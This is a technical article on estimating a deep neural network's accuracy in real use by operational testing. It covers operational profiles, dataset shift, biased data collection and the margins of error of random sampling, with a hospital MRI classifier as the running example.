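# Operational testing of deep neural networks: estimating accuracy under an operational profile

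## What operational testing estimates

Operational testing estimates how often a deep neural network will give correct outputs on the inputs it meets in actual use. Testers collect inputs from where the network is used, have people label a small sample of them with the correct answers, and infer the network's accuracy from that sample. The method comes from software reliability engineering, which has modeled program failures probabilistically since the late 1960s.

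*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019), which brought this kind of sampling to neural networks, describes a hospital about to adopt a network that sorts MRI images into malignant and benign. A foreign company trained the network on its proprietary data, so the hospital needs to find out how well it works on local patients and scanners. Scans are easy to get, since the hospital can image patients and volunteers, but confirming a diagnosis is expensive because it takes expert judgement, laboratory tests and in some cases a biopsy. The hospital might hold twenty thousand scans and be able to confirm the diagnosis for two hundred of them.

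A classification network takes an input x and computes a probability p(y = i | x) for each class i. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. If a scan gets 0.93 for benign and 0.07 for malignant, the predicted label is benign and the confidence is 0.93. That figure reflects what the network learned from its training data, so the proportion of such scans that are benign at a particular hospital may not be 93%. A regression network outputs a number instead of a class, such as a steering angle for an image from a car's camera, and usually gives no confidence value.

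### Reliability as a property of use

Lyu's *Introduction* to a handbook on software reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. The definition must include the environment because the same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another.

Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, dates the first software reliability model to 1967. A year later, at a NATO conference on software engineering, two speakers complained that customers had to buy software "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". They wanted to measure a program's performance by experiment, with enough experiments to reach the required degree of confidence. Edsger Dijkstra argued at the same conference that nobody can establish a program's quality after it is written,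 because the grounds for trusting it lie in how it was designed. His approach is hard to apply to a neural network because, as Li and colleagues point out, the network's computation steps are visible but nobody has a workable account of what the individual neurons do with a given input. Customers therefore have to rely on experiments.

*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) argues that statistics can be applied to a deterministic program because the randomness comes from how the program is used, even though an input that makes it fail once will make it fail every time. Cleanroom was a development process at IBM in which programmers checked their code by mathematical argument instead of debugging it. Testers then ran the finished code on scenarios drawn from a probability distribution of expected use to certify its mean time to failure.

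Mills and colleagues also had data showing why the number of errors in the code is a poor measure of reliability. In IBM's major products, some errors caused a failure every 18 months, and others less than once in 5,000 years. Removing more than 60 percent of the errors could reduce the failure rate by less than 3 percent. The same article mentions C. K. Cho's proposal to measure software by the ratio of correct outputs to total outputs, which is very nearly the accuracy of a neural network.

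John Musa and colleagues at AT&T developed a similar approach. O'Reilly's *Cleanroom Software Certification* traces both approaches to older industries, where inspectors test random samples of a product under conditions typical of use. Musa and Ackerman's *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989) defines a program's operational profile as the specification of its inputs and their relative frequencies. In operational testing of deep neural networks, the term means the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive in use.

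One of Musa and Ackerman's applications resembles the hospital's situation. A supplier claims that its software meets the customer's reliability requirement, and the customer wants to check. They agree on an operational profile, and the customer runs tests drawn at random from it and records when failures occur. Suppose the requirement is 0.1 failures per hour of processor time. After a first failure at 8 hours and a second at 16, the customer would not have enough evidence to decide and would keep testing. If the third failure did not occur until hour 62, the customer could accept the software.

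### Debug testing and operational testing

Most testing of ordinary software looks for failures so that programmers can remove the causes, and testers pick inputs that seem likely to break the program. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and distinguish it from operational testing. In operational testing, testers draw inputs as they will occur in use, picking each input t with its probability Q(t) under the operational profile, and wait for failures to turn up.

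Only the second procedure leads directly to a failure rate. The probability φ that the program fails on a random input from the profile is the sum of Q(t) over all the inputs on which it fails. The probability that it survives m independent runs is then

R(m) = (1 − φ)^m.

If φ is 0.01, for example, the chance of 100 runs without a failure is about 37 percent. The share of failures in a random sample from the profile estimates φ, but the share among debug tests need not be related to φ, because it depends on how well the testers guess where the program is weak.

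Debug testing can improve a program more than operational testing does. Frankl and colleagues consider a simple case where all the failing inputs belong to one group and programmers repair the whole group as soon as any test hits it. Let q be the probability that a random input from the profile falls in the group, and d the probability that a debug test does. After T tests, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)^T with operational testing and q(1 − d)^T with debug testing, so debug testing leaves the program more reliable whenever d is larger than q. Testers with good intuitions will often meet that condition. With several groups, operational testing can do better, because debug testers may spend their effort on failures that users would hardly ever see. For programs that fail extremely rarely, debug testing is the only realistic hope of further improvement, but it cannot demonstrate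 that the program has become that reliable.

Early work on testing neural networks was mostly debug testing. Researchers generated adversarial examples, inputs with slight changes that fool the network, and measured how many neurons their tests activated. Li and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for debug testing apply poorly to neural networks. A programmer can hope to write a program that is correct on every input, but anyone who trains a network expects it to be wrong on a small portion of inputs, so a tester learns little from one more wrong output. They also argue that a test without a context is meaningless, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm beats the others over all possible contexts. The theorem averages over every conceivable context, including ones nobody will ever encounter, so it seems to me too general to support their argument much.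 The hospital needs a test in its own context for a more ordinary reason, which is that its patients and scanners differ from the supplier's.

### Operational accuracy

Let X be a random input that follows the operational profile, and let H(x) be 1 if the network's output for input x is correct and 0 if it is a misprediction. Operational accuracy is the expected value

θ = E[H(X)],

which is the probability that the network is right on an input drawn from the profile. It equals 1 − φ, with φ the failure probability of Frankl and colleagues. Notation varies between papers, and some use θ for the failure probability.

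In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) explicitly relate accuracy, the probability of not mispredicting, to the older field's concept of reliability, the probability of not failing. Unlike reliability in that field, accuracy does not involve running time. A network that classifies scans handles each one separately, so testers can count inputs instead of hours.

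Nobody can write down the profile of a hospital's future scans as a formula. Testers therefore work with an operational dataset, a large set of N unlabelled inputs collected from the place of use, and define accuracy as the share of correct outputs over that set:

θ_N = (1/N) × [H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(x_N)].

If the network is right on 18,400 of the hospital's 20,000 scans, θ_N is 92 percent. How close θ_N is to θ depends on how well the collected scans represent future ones, which no method of sampling the collected scans can determine.

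For regression there is no simple right or wrong. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, take the absolute difference δᵢ between the true and the predicted value for each input and average the squares:

Δ = (1/N) × [δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²].

They then treat 1 − Δ as the counterpart of accuracy. Li and colleagues do this for networks that predict steering angles and report 90.4 percent for one of them. This figure depends on the unit used for the angle and would be negative if the errors were large enough, so it is not a share of correct outputs. Testers who want a probability can instead set a tolerance, such as two degrees, and count every larger error as a failure, so that H and θ apply again.

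### The labelling problem

The hospital could compute θ_N exactly by labelling all N scans, but labels cost money. Li and colleagues therefore set the task of estimating a trained network's accuracy on N unlabelled inputs, with as small an error as possible, by choosing and labelling only n of them, where n is much smaller than N. In their main experiments, n, the label budget, ranged from 35 to 180, and the operational dataset contained up to 50,000 images.

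The simplest method is simple random sampling, which gives every input the same chance of selection. The accuracy estimate is the share of correct outputs among the n labelled inputs. It is unbiased, so its average over repeated samples equals the true value, but the estimate from any single sample can be off by a margin that shrinks slowly as n grows. Testers may be able to do better by using information about the unlabelled inputs. They can run the network on all N inputs without labelling them and record every predicted label, every confidence and the activity of every neuron. If some of these quantities correlate with mispredictions, testers can use them to choose which inputs to label.

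Many testers also want to find mispredictions, which developers can use to retrain the network. Random sampling is poor at this because a representative sample contains mispredictions in about the same proportion as the operational dataset. If a network is right 98 percent of the time, 200 labels will reveal about four mispredictions. Guerriero and colleagues regard the other 196 labels as largely wasted from the developer's point of view, and in *DeepSample* they aim to combine a small labelled set, a trustworthy estimate and many exposed mispredictions.

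Li and colleagues doubt that a single wrong output helps anyone repair a network. They may well be right, but retraining uses many failing inputs together, so looking for failures, as debug testing does, still has some use. However, a tester who deliberately picks inputs that look likely to fail will see failures more often than they occur in operation. The share of correct outputs will then understate the accuracy unless the estimator corrects for how the tester chose the inputs.

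### Why accuracy on a held-out test set is a different quantity

Suppliers normally report accuracy on a held-out test set, labelled examples not used in training. This figure is also the average of H over a sample, but the sample comes from the supplier's data. Lower image quality alone can make accuracy in operation differ from this figure. When Li and colleagues reduced the resolution of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of the network VGG-19 fell from 72.7 to 63.3 percent.

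A better-known experiment shows that accuracy can fall even when researchers try to build a new test set the same way as the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images in ten classes. They went back to the original image sources and repeated the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Every network they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The networks that scored highest on the original test sets fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 82.9 to 72.2 percent on ImageNet.

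To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rates into three parts. Write L_S and L_S′ for a network's error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ for its error rates on the distributions from which the two sets come. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The last term is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, it should stay within about one percentage point, far too little to explain the drop in accuracy. The first term measures how much years of tuning on the same test set had inflated the networks' measured accuracy. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the most recent and most heavily tuned networks should then have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than the older ones. The ranking of the networks also hardly changed. The remaining explanation is the middle term, a difference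 between the two distributions that the researchers had tried to avoid.

Later work explained a good part of that difference. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who accept a label as correct for an image. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that this measurement is noisy with only about ten workers per image. The new candidates came from a pool with many poor images, so a high score was more likely to be luck for a new candidate than for an ImageNet image with the same score. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues were left with an unexplained drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, out of the original 11.7.

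I read this correction as evidence against using a test-set score as a forecast. Careful researchers tried to reproduce a distribution, and a mistake too subtle to show up in their own checks caused most of a drop of more than ten points. The hospital's patients differ from the supplier's in ways that nobody has tried to match, so a buyer cannot use test-set scores to predict how many patients will get a wrong result. The stable ranking does suggest that the scores can help a buyer choose between networks, at least when the new inputs are as similar to the old ones as they were here.

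H itself is also open to question. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, reexamined the ImageNet result with 315 networks and attributed much of the drop to photographs that show several objects but carry only one official label, so that a network that names one of the other objects is marked wrong. When they allowed each network as many guesses as the image had valid labels, and scored the guesses against all of those labels, the accuracy gap between the old and new test sets narrowed substantially. Testers who label operational data must likewise decide what counts as a correct output before they can estimate how often the network produces one.

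## The operational profile when inputs are images, text or sensor data

For ordinary software, an operational profile is a table that a project team can fill in. John Musa published a procedure for doing so in 1993. The team lists the kinds of customer who buy the system and estimates each kind's share of total use. It divides each customer's use among groups of users, and each group's use among the system's modes, such as normal running and maintenance. For each mode, it lists the functions that users want and matches them to operations, which are the tasks as programmers have built them. Multiplying the shares gives a probability for every operation. If large firms account for 60 percent of use, clerks for half of the use at large firms, and printing invoices for a fifth of what those clerks do, then clerks at large firms printing invoices account for 6 percent of all use.

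*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives a complete profile for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. Subscribers enter the numbers where they can be reached, and the system forwards their calls or tries their pagers.

| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
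| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 |
| Entry of phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Testers allocate test cases in proportion to the frequencies in the table. In a version of the example in Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on the software testing website StickyMinds, fax calls make up 17 percent of use and so receive 85 of the 500 test cases. Within an operation, testers choose with equal probability among groups of input values that the program processes differently, such as destination numbers inside and outside the local calling area. The profile therefore doesn't record how often each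 group occurs within an operation. Strictly proportional allocation would leave hardware recovery untested, since it occurs once in a million operations, so Musa has testers adjust the allocation for critical operations.

Musa did not think the probabilities were hard to find. They may come from a previous release or, for a new product, from the business case, which has to estimate how much customers will use each function. Teams can also measure use in the field or, if all else fails, make a reasonable guess. In the StickyMinds article, Musa argues that a profile with errors is far better than none. This is convincing when teams use the profile to decide where to focus testing, but less convincing when they use it to estimate accuracy, because errors in the probabilities carry over into the estimate.

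### Why a table cannot list a network's inputs

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels takes one of 256 values, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. Almost all of them look like static, and no camera or scanner will ever produce them. The images that do occur are still too many to list, and hardly any will occur twice. Text and sensor data present the same difficulty. Fifty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^235 sequences, nearly all of them gibberish, and a recording from a heart monitor or a vibration sensor is a long list of numbers.

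Fone Follower also has a vast number of possible inputs if each combination of phone numbers and times counts as a separate input. Its table is short because programmers wrote the same code for all fax calls, so one fax call can reasonably represent many others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which programmers can make ignore spaces so that "17+25" gives the same answer however the user spaces it. Nobody can give a similar guarantee for a neural network. Two photographs that look identical to a person may receive different labels, so a row for "photograph of a dog" would include both inputs the network labels correctly and inputs it labels incorrectly.

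Testers of neural networks have represented the operational profile as a large collection of real inputs, a probability density fitted to such a collection, or a list of situations, each with a probability.

### An operational dataset as a sample of use

The simplest substitute is the operational dataset itself. Testers give each of its N inputs a probability of 1/N, as though future inputs would be random draws from this collection. They do not have to model anything, so the hospital does not need to know how often patients move in the scanner. Its scans will contain blurred images in roughly the right proportion. Li and colleagues and Guerriero and colleagues also used this form of profile in their sampling methods. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) knew of no other work on testing machine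 learning that explicitly took the profile into account, and described the field as still in its infancy.

The dataset also gives the frequency of anything a computer can measure on every input, such as brightness. If the N inputs are independent draws from the true profile, θ_N will be close to the operational accuracy θ. For a network that is right 92 percent of the time, the two typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points with 20,000 independent scans.

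The assumption of independent draws from the true profile is a problem because nothing in the dataset can confirm it, and a larger dataset collected in the same faulty way will have the same fault. Even a perfect random sample provides little information about rare inputs. A condition that affects one scan in 10,000 has a 14 percent chance of being absent from all 20,000 scans, in which case its estimated probability is zero. This hardly matters for average accuracy, which such a condition can change by at most 0.01 percentage points, but it matters a great deal if a mistake under that condition could kill someone.

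### A probability density fitted to the data

A dataset assigns probability only to the exact inputs it contains. Some methods also need probabilities for other inputs, for instance when testers generate variations of real images and have to decide how much each should count. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the profile as a probability density Op(x) over all possible inputs. The failure probability φ is then an integral of Op(x) over the inputs the network mispredicts, instead of a sum.

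They estimate the density by kernel density estimation, which places a small hill of probability on every collected input and averages the hills. With n inputs X₁, …, X_n in d dimensions, the estimate at a point x is

Op̂(x) = (1 / (n h^d)) × [K((x − X₁)/h) + … + K((x − X_n)/h)].

K is the shape of the hill, often a bell curve, and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. A very small bandwidth leaves a spike on each collected input and almost nothing between them, which is little better than the dataset. A very large one spreads probability over inputs that never occur. Testers can choose h by cross-validation, fitting the density to part of the data with different bandwidths and keeping the one that gives the highest density to the rest.

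This works well in two dimensions. Zhao and colleagues' main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes, loosely representing red and green traffic lights. They used a bell curve with a bandwidth of 0.2, divided the square into 250 by 250 cells, and estimated each cell's probability as the density at its centre times its area. The method weights the cells' test results by these probabilities and combines them into a reliability estimate. To see how uncertain the density was, they drew new datasets from the original with replacement, refitted the density to each, and measured how much the results varied.

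Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a single bandwidth no longer suits every direction. The general form of the method uses a matrix of bandwidths. For 784 pixels, this matrix contains 307,720 separate numbers, many more than the hospital has scans. A straightforward calculation also takes a lot of memory and time, because it stores every collected image and compares each new one with all of them. Zhao and colleagues point to faster algorithms that avoid most of the comparisons.

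No algorithm can make up for the shortage of data, however. For a smooth density and the best possible bandwidth, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)). Halving it takes about 3 times as much data in two dimensions, 8 times as much in eight, and 2^197 (about 2 × 10^59) times as much in 784.

Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted the density to compressed versions of the images in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild it from them. It described each MNIST digit by 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph by 16, and the space of these numbers is called the latent space. One reason to expect this to work is that an image's label depends on features such as the loop of a 9 and hardly at all on single pixels. Shifting a digit sideways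 by two pixels changes hundreds of pixel values but may barely change its position in the latent space.

When the autoencoder discards a detail during compression, the operational profile can't capture how often that detail occurs. If it reconstructs a grainy image as a clean one, grainy and clean images can share a position in the latent space, although the network under test may fail only on the grainy ones. An image unlike anything in the training data also gets a position, possibly in a region where the estimated density is high. Text must be converted into an embedding, a list of numbers, before anyone can fit a density to it, and Zhao warns that two requests with similar embeddings are not necessarily the same request.

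A fitted density is also no more representative than its data. Zhao and colleagues assume that the dataset is a random sample from the profile, but acknowledge that this may well be false, because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the network learns every class. CIFAR-10, for example, has 6,000 images of each of its ten classes, so frogs and lorries are equally likely under a density fitted to it. They propose fitting the density to separate unlabelled data from earlier applications or simulations, adjusted by experts where necessary. Testers who have good data of this kind can usually sample from it directly, and need the density only if they also want to test inputs that nobody has collected.

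### Situations with a probability for each

The remaining substitute is closest to Musa's table. Testers divide all possible inputs into situations, or subdomains, such as night-time images in rain, and estimate how often each occurs. If subdomain k has probability p_k and the network's accuracy within it is θ_k, then

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a network that tells dogs from cats to show how much the probabilities in an operational profile matter. The network recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Both tested correctly, but a customer in Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, will experience an accuracy of 90.7 percent. Either tester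 could have calculated this figure by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by the proportions of each in Germany.

Developers of self-driving vehicles already describe situations in detail through an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a vehicle is designed to work, such as types of road, weather and times of day. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives these conditions for an automated valet parking system from a risk analysis. It takes broad classes of environmental condition from a graph of the abilities the system needs and what each ability depends on. Engineers then start from a hazardous event, work back through the events that could cause it, and add measurable attributes such as rain intensity and fog density.

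A list of permitted conditions becomes an operational profile only when each condition, and each combination of conditions, has a frequency. Fog is on such a list because it can cause an accident, whether a car park has fog twice a year or every morning. The network's accuracy can therefore differ greatly between two car parks with the same design domain. Testing every combination equally often does not solve this, because it treats all combinations as equally common.

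The practical difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten attributes with four values each have over a million combinations, and weather offices don't publish a frequency for each one. Wiesbrock proposes a way to construct these frequencies from much less information and demonstrates it on obstacle detection for a train.

The modeller begins with an ontology, here a tree-like diagram of everything that can appear in a scene and the values its properties can take. For example, a railway track has three to seven sections, each with a length, curvature and direction, and the weather has properties such as rainfall, visibility and wind. Every real scene fits exactly one combination of values, and Wiesbrock calls each combination an abstract test case.

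The modeller then enters the frequency of each property, ignoring the others. These marginal distributions are easy to look up or reason out. Each season has a probability of 0.25, and left and right curves have a probability of 0.5 each. Wind speeds in Germany follow a known family of distributions, so a couple of parameters give the frequency of strong wind. In the example, urban lines make up 0.1 of the track and freight lines 0.4.

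Properties also depend on one another, and the modeller records these dependencies as arrows in the diagram. Some arrows represent logical rules, such as no snow when it is warm or hot. Others represent tendencies, such as temperature rising towards midday and then falling, or high-speed lines having longer and straighter sections than urban ones. The modeller can add season and time of day to the diagram because they explain several of these tendencies. For example, snow and a low sun occur together because both are typical of winter.

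An algorithm then looks for a set of joint frequencies, called a coupling, that fits both the marginal distributions and the arrows. Suppose that it snows 5 percent of the time and is cold 30 percent of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, snow in warm weather would have a probability of 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5 percent. The rule sets this probability to zero, so all the snow falls in cold weather. That leaves 25 percent for cold weather without snow and 70 percent for warm weather without snow.

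For a tendency, let F(t) be the typical temperature at time of day t. The algorithm chooses the joint distribution p(T, t) of temperature and time that makes the sum of

|T − F(t)| × p(T, t)

over all temperatures and times as small as possible, while keeping the known frequencies of temperatures and times. This is an optimal transport problem, for which standard software exists. The result follows the curve F as tightly as the marginal distributions allow, which is usually tighter than in reality. The modeller can loosen it with a noise parameter, and the algorithm then rescales the joint frequencies so that the marginal distributions stay correct.

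The couplings supply the conditional probabilities for a Bayesian network, a diagram of which properties depend on which. A computer can use it to generate a scene by choosing each property in turn, given the ones it depends on. It might choose an urban line with five sections, the first a short curve to the left. If a word stands for a range, such as "fast" for 50 to 150 km/h, the computer picks a number uniformly from that range, such as 87 km/h. A simulator can then render the images on which testers run the neural network.

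Testers can use the same profile to reinterpret old results by assigning each test to its situation and reweighting, as with the dogs and cats. They can also set requirements for part of the profile. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 10^8. It misses people with light skin once in 10^10 cases and people with dark skin twice in 10^8, so with equal numbers of both it roughly meets the requirement on average but fails it for people with dark skin. To test one group alone with the right mix of scenes, testers can restrict the profile to that group and rescale its probabilities to add up to 1.

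Wiesbrock divides situations until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically. Where the failure rate varies within a situation, drawing uniformly from a range can distort the result. Suppose the network fails mainly on vehicles above 130 km/h, and few vehicles go that fast. Drawing speeds uniformly between 50 and 150 km/h will then overestimate the failure rate. The joint frequencies also depend on judgement, because many joint distributions fit the same marginals, and the modeller chooses among them by setting a curve and a noise parameter. The modeller can check these choices against field data, but only for combinations that someone has measured together.

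The railway model is still a demonstration. For simplicity, Wiesbrock assumed that several distributions were uniform and left out dependencies such as cars slowing down near a crossing. A research project on automatic trains used a rudimentary version to produce scenes for testing an object detector, and a thorough comparison with conventional testing is the planned next step. Until then, the main argument for the method is that customer and tester must write down their assumptions, so both can dispute them.

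### How operational data become distorted

All of these profiles depend on records of use, but buyers want an estimate before deployment, when the system has not yet been used. The hospital can scan volunteers, but most will be healthy, so malignant tumours will be rarer than among its patients. Data from an older system may come from a different camera or scanner, and a difference in resolution alone can change the accuracy, as it did for Li and colleagues. Users may also behave differently once the new system is in place.

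Testers need to collect data on rare conditions deliberately. A railway operator might keep every recording made in snow and one in a hundred of those made on dry days. This is harmless as long as the operator notes the rates, because each dry recording can then be counted a hundred times. Without the rates, snow would appear far more common than it is. Zhao likewise recommends targeted collection for rare but serious cases, provided the analysis accounts for the sampling design.

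Logging rules can do the same damage without anyone intending it. For example, a car might upload every image on which the driver overrides the network, plus a random tenth of the others. If the network is right on 980 of 1,000 images and the driver overrides it only on the 20 errors, the log will contain 98 correct images and 20 errors, so the accuracy will appear to be 83 percent instead of 98. Counting each randomly kept image ten times corrects this. If the car uploads only the overrides, no weighting can recover the accuracy, because the log contains no images from ordinary driving. User complaints and ratings have the same defect, and nobody knows how people decide whether to send them.

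Privacy protections also remove data unevenly. Patients who refuse to share their scans may differ from those who agree, and rules on deleting or anonymizing records can leave too few examples from small groups. For such groups, Zhao suggests statistical models that also use information from larger groups. These models make the estimates more stable but assume that the groups are to some extent alike.

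Video causes a different problem. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 20,000 images in about 11 minutes, and nearly all of them show the same street in the same light. Zhao notes that duplicates, images acquired together and neighbouring miles of driving are all related in this way, so that a large number of observations can carry much less information than the same number of independent ones. For clips of m frames each, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent frames as

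N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the network's being right on one frame and on another from the same clip. With 20,000 frames in 100 clips of 200 and a correlation of 0.5, N_eff is about 199. The typical difference between θ_N and θ for a network that is right 92 percent of the time then grows from 0.2 to about 1.9 percentage points. Labelling more of the same frames will not reduce it, since labels only help to determine θ_N. The testers need more clips, from other streets and other days.

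### Representative samples and public benchmarks

An operational dataset is representative if each kind of input was as likely to be collected as it is to occur in use, or if testers know how the probabilities differed and can correct for it. Including some of every kind is not enough for an accuracy estimate. If the profile is a fitted density, the probability of each region must match how often inputs from that region occur in use. Whether it does depends on the data, the bandwidth and the autoencoder. If the profile divides inputs into situations, the share of each situation must be right and the tests within it must be typical of it. For example, testing "rain" only in drizzle can make the estimate wrong even when every share is right.

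The data alone cannot show any of this. Zhao proposes checking whether a profile helps predict results in later operation. The hospital could estimate the network's accuracy for the coming quarter, then compare that estimate with the accuracy measured against the diagnoses doctors confirm in that time. A close match would not prove the profile right, since errors in it can cancel out, but a large discrepancy would show that the profile, the labels or the network had changed or been wrong from the start.

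Public benchmarks rarely have such a link to a place of use. Their makers choose images that are clear enough to label, and often include equal numbers of every class because they want to compare networks. Zhao treats a public dataset as only a proxy for operation until somebody establishes how the two are related. A buyer who knows how common each class is locally can reweight the benchmark's results, as with the dogs and cats, but this corrects only the mix of classes, not the images within each class. Accuracy still fell on the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, although it had the same mix of classes as the original.

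## Random sampling: margins of error and the number of labels needed

With simple random sampling, the accuracy estimate is the share of correct outputs among the n labelled inputs:

θ̂ = (1/n) × [H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(x_n)].

If the hospital's network is right on 180 of 200 labelled scans, θ̂ is 90 percent.

Each H(xᵢ) is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is θ. The expected value of the average is then nθ/n = θ, which makes the estimator unbiased. For the variance, note that H² = H because H is only ever 0 or 1. The variance of a single H is therefore E[H²] − (E[H])² = θ − θ² = θ(1 − θ). Variances of independent draws add up, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so

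Var(θ̂) = θ(1 − θ)/n.

The square root of this is the standard error. When n is large, θ̂ roughly follows a normal distribution and falls within 1.96 standard errors of θ in 95 percent of samples. At 90 percent accuracy and 200 labels, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points, and the margin of error is ±4.2 points. For a margin of m, testers need

n = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/m²

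labels, which is about 3,460 for ±1 point at the same accuracy.

| Accuracy | Margin with 200 labels | Labels for ±1 point | Labels for ±10% of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±6.9 points | 9,600 | 380 |
| 70% | ±6.4 points | 8,070 | 900 |
| 90% | ±4.2 points | 3,460 | 3,460 |
| 95% | ±3.0 points | 1,820 | 7,300 |
| 98% | ±1.9 points | 750 | 18,800 |

More accurate networks have a narrower margin in percentage points, but a wider one relative to their failure rate. At an estimated accuracy of 98 percent, a margin of 1.9 points means that the failure rate might be as low as 0.1 percent or as high as 3.9 percent, nearly twice the estimate. Testers don't know θ in advance, so they plan with a guess, or with 50 percent as the worst case, and put θ̂ into the formula after testing.

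Li and colleagues warn against the common belief that 30 labels make a large sample. At 90 percent accuracy, 30 labels give a margin of ±10.7 points. The budgets in their main experiments, 35 to 180 labels, would give margins between ±9.9 and ±4.4 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many labels, so it is worth looking for sampling methods with a smaller variance.

### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

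The hospital would not label the same scan twice. Without replacement, the draws are slightly dependent, because every correct output in the sample leaves one fewer among the remaining scans. Write σ² for θ_N(1 − θ_N) and c for the covariance between two draws. If the hospital labelled all N scans, the total number of correct outputs would be fixed and its variance would be zero, so Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0 and c = −σ²/(N − 1). For n draws this gives

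Var(θ̂) = (θ_N(1 − θ_N)/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

With 200 labels and 90 percent accuracy, the margin of error is ±3.9 percentage points for a dataset of 2,000 scans, ±4.1 for 20,000 and ±4.2 for 20 million. Precision depends almost entirely on the number of labels, so a hospital with a large archive needs barely more labels than a small clinic does.

The correction applies only to θ_N, the accuracy on the collected scans. The uncorrected formula applies to θ, the accuracy on future scans, provided the collected scans are independent draws from the operational profile.

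### Intervals for networks that are nearly always right

One of the networks that Guerriero and colleagues tested classifies handwritten digits with 99.05 percent accuracy. The probability that it classifies all 50 images in a random sample correctly is 0.9905^50, or 62 percent. Their experiment used samples of at least 50 images. At one of the smaller sample sizes, 18 of 30 random samples contained no mispredictions and so gave an accuracy estimate of 100 percent.

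They also found that random sampling overestimated the accuracy in most cases. An unbiased estimator can do this when failures are rare, because most samples contain slightly too few failures, while a minority contain enough extra failures to bring the average estimate down to the true accuracy.

The usual margin of error is unreliable here. If all 50 outputs are correct, θ̂(1 − θ̂) is zero and the interval contains only 100 percent. With one misprediction, it runs from 94.1 to 101.9 percent. For the digit network, a nominal 95 percent interval from 50 labels contains the true accuracy only about 38 percent of the time, because every sample without a failure gives an interval that excludes it.

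The normal approximation can also be inaccurate in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. With 100 questions per test, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the interval behaves erratically and that textbook rules for when the approximation is safe are misleading.

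The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the approximation by using the binomial distribution directly. Suppose the network is right on s of n inputs. The lower limit is the accuracy at which a result of s or more would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which a result of s or fewer would. In symbols, with S the number of correct outputs,

P(S ≥ s | θ_L) = 0.025 and P(S ≤ s | θ_U) = 0.025.

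If all n outputs are correct, the upper limit is 100 percent and the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), which is 92.9 percent for 50 labels. With one misprediction in 50, the interval is 89.4 to 99.9 percent. With 180 correct out of 200, it is 85.0 to 93.8 percent, and the normal approximation gives a similar 85.8 to 94.2 percent.
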